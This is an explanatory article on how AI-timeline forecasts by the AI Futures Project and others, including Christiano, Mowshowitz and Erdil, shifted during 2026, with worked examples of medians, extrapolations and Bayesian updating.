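Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 to be the group's prediction. The group had kept that year because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the rest of the team also considered it one of the most likely.

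A forecast's most likely year can come well before its median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance, 2029 a 10 per cent chance and 2030 an 8 per cent chance, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent.

The group's next forecasts concerned an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. These are the medians:

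| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave their reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its estimates of the length of tasks AI can do, and new models were continuing the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also used his judgement to lower the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters' overall views rest partly on their models and partly on intuition.

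In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in May 2028.

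The group found it somewhat encouraging that this method gave similar dates to two others, one based on task length and one based on AI companies' revenue. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

The group also checked how closely events were following *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. How much AI speeds up AI research mattered most to the scenario, and by the group's own figures that speedup was only 17 per cent of the predicted amount.

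METR's report on Anthropic appeared three months after the August forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

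All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

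The group reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also took its existing model and kept only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. It moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because most of those futures had been growing too fast to meet that condition.

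Discarding the futures that do not fit the result makes sense only if the model is right, and a result that had a 4 per cent chance under the model is a reason to doubt it. Suppose someone was 80 per cent sure of the model and thought a result this high had a 25 per cent chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the result, they should be only about 39 per cent sure of the model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

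The reading itself may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.24, much closer to what METR had expected in August.

### Christiano and the sceptics

In November, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. His one in three estimate also means that he thinks superintelligence will probably take longer than a year, although many reports of the interview focused on the twelve months.

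Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a feedback loop in software alone would take off within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil does not think the evidence shows that better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after the latest date by which Patel expects superintelligence.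 Naam also doubts an explosion, because he thinks the present loop is far too weak.

Even Erdil expects AI to improve quickly. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely. Both think an explosion is likely enough that governments need a plan, and they disagree mostly about how far the feedback loop will go once it starts.

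### How much depends on one number

The speed-up of 1.7 in November and the 1.2 used for May suggest a simple forecast. As in the August method, suppose that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. It rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, so it multiplies by 3.5 every six months. A tenfold speed-up means an excess of 9, and the time needed to reach it is:

6 × log(9 ÷ 0.7) ÷ log(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = 12 months

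AI research would then run at ten times its old pace by about November 2027. But nobody measured the speed-up in May directly. If it was 1.4, the excess grew only from 0.4 to 0.7, and the same formula gives 27 months, which moves the tenfold pace to early 2029.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Time to tenfold if the excess grows exponentially | Time to tenfold if it grows by the same amount every six months |
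|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 12 months | 8 years |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 27 months | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 19 months | 14 years |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.5 years | 42 years |

Either figure for November is within METR's margin of error. The choice of curve matters even more. Two points cannot distinguish an exponential from a straight line, since both can pass through them. Theory gives some reason to prefer the exponential while the loop is strengthening, but the rising difficulty of research is a reason against it.

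More data has not settled how fast AI will improve. METR first suggested from six data points that the length of task AI can do had begun to grow faster in 2024, and results from later models confirmed it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from seven. Over two years, the faster rate multiplies the length by 116, compared with 11 at the slower rate. The post's guess was that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Some readers noticed that the trend also depended on how reliable the AI had to be. The length of task it completed half the time kept growing rapidly, while the length it completed 80 per cent of the time seemed to have returned to the older trend.

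### Why agreement among forecasters proves little

Several well-known forecasts moved closer together in November, but much of the movement had the same cause. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest influence on their new dates. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that he was already shortening his timelines when he heard Christiano's interview, which led him to shorten them further. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

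Forecasts by members of one group have the same problem. In August Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the survey data suggested, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but three medians reached this way provide less evidence than three independent ones. The three methods that agreed in August were not independent either, because the same people chose the inputs to each.

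Much of the evidence that could settle these disagreements is secret. The figure of 1.7, for example, depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders cannot check. Secrecy can also make outsiders too slow to revise their forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave only a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research sooner than they did. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have believed such people months earlier, instead of waiting for METR to visit. But companies that sell AI gain from exciting predictions about it, so outsiders had a reason to discount what their researchers said.

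Some forecasts seem to disagree because they are about different events. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good only at AI research. White-collar automation requires skill in every desk job, and Erdil's full automation is broader still. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were predicting when most of a panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a laboratory builds it. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and the panel's agreement in 2035 without contradiction. The AI Futures Project also changed its main milestone from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher between August and November, so its revisions do not all concern the same event.

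Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Lifland and colleagues published theirs quickly because they want companies to pause or slow down. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, with a five-part proposal for legislation.

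A forecast that assumes no slowdown is different from a forecast of what will happen. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 per cent if nobody slows down and 10 per cent if governments or companies do, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 per cent. If there is a slowdown and 2027 ends without such a system, nobody will be able to tell whether the 60 per cent was reasonable.
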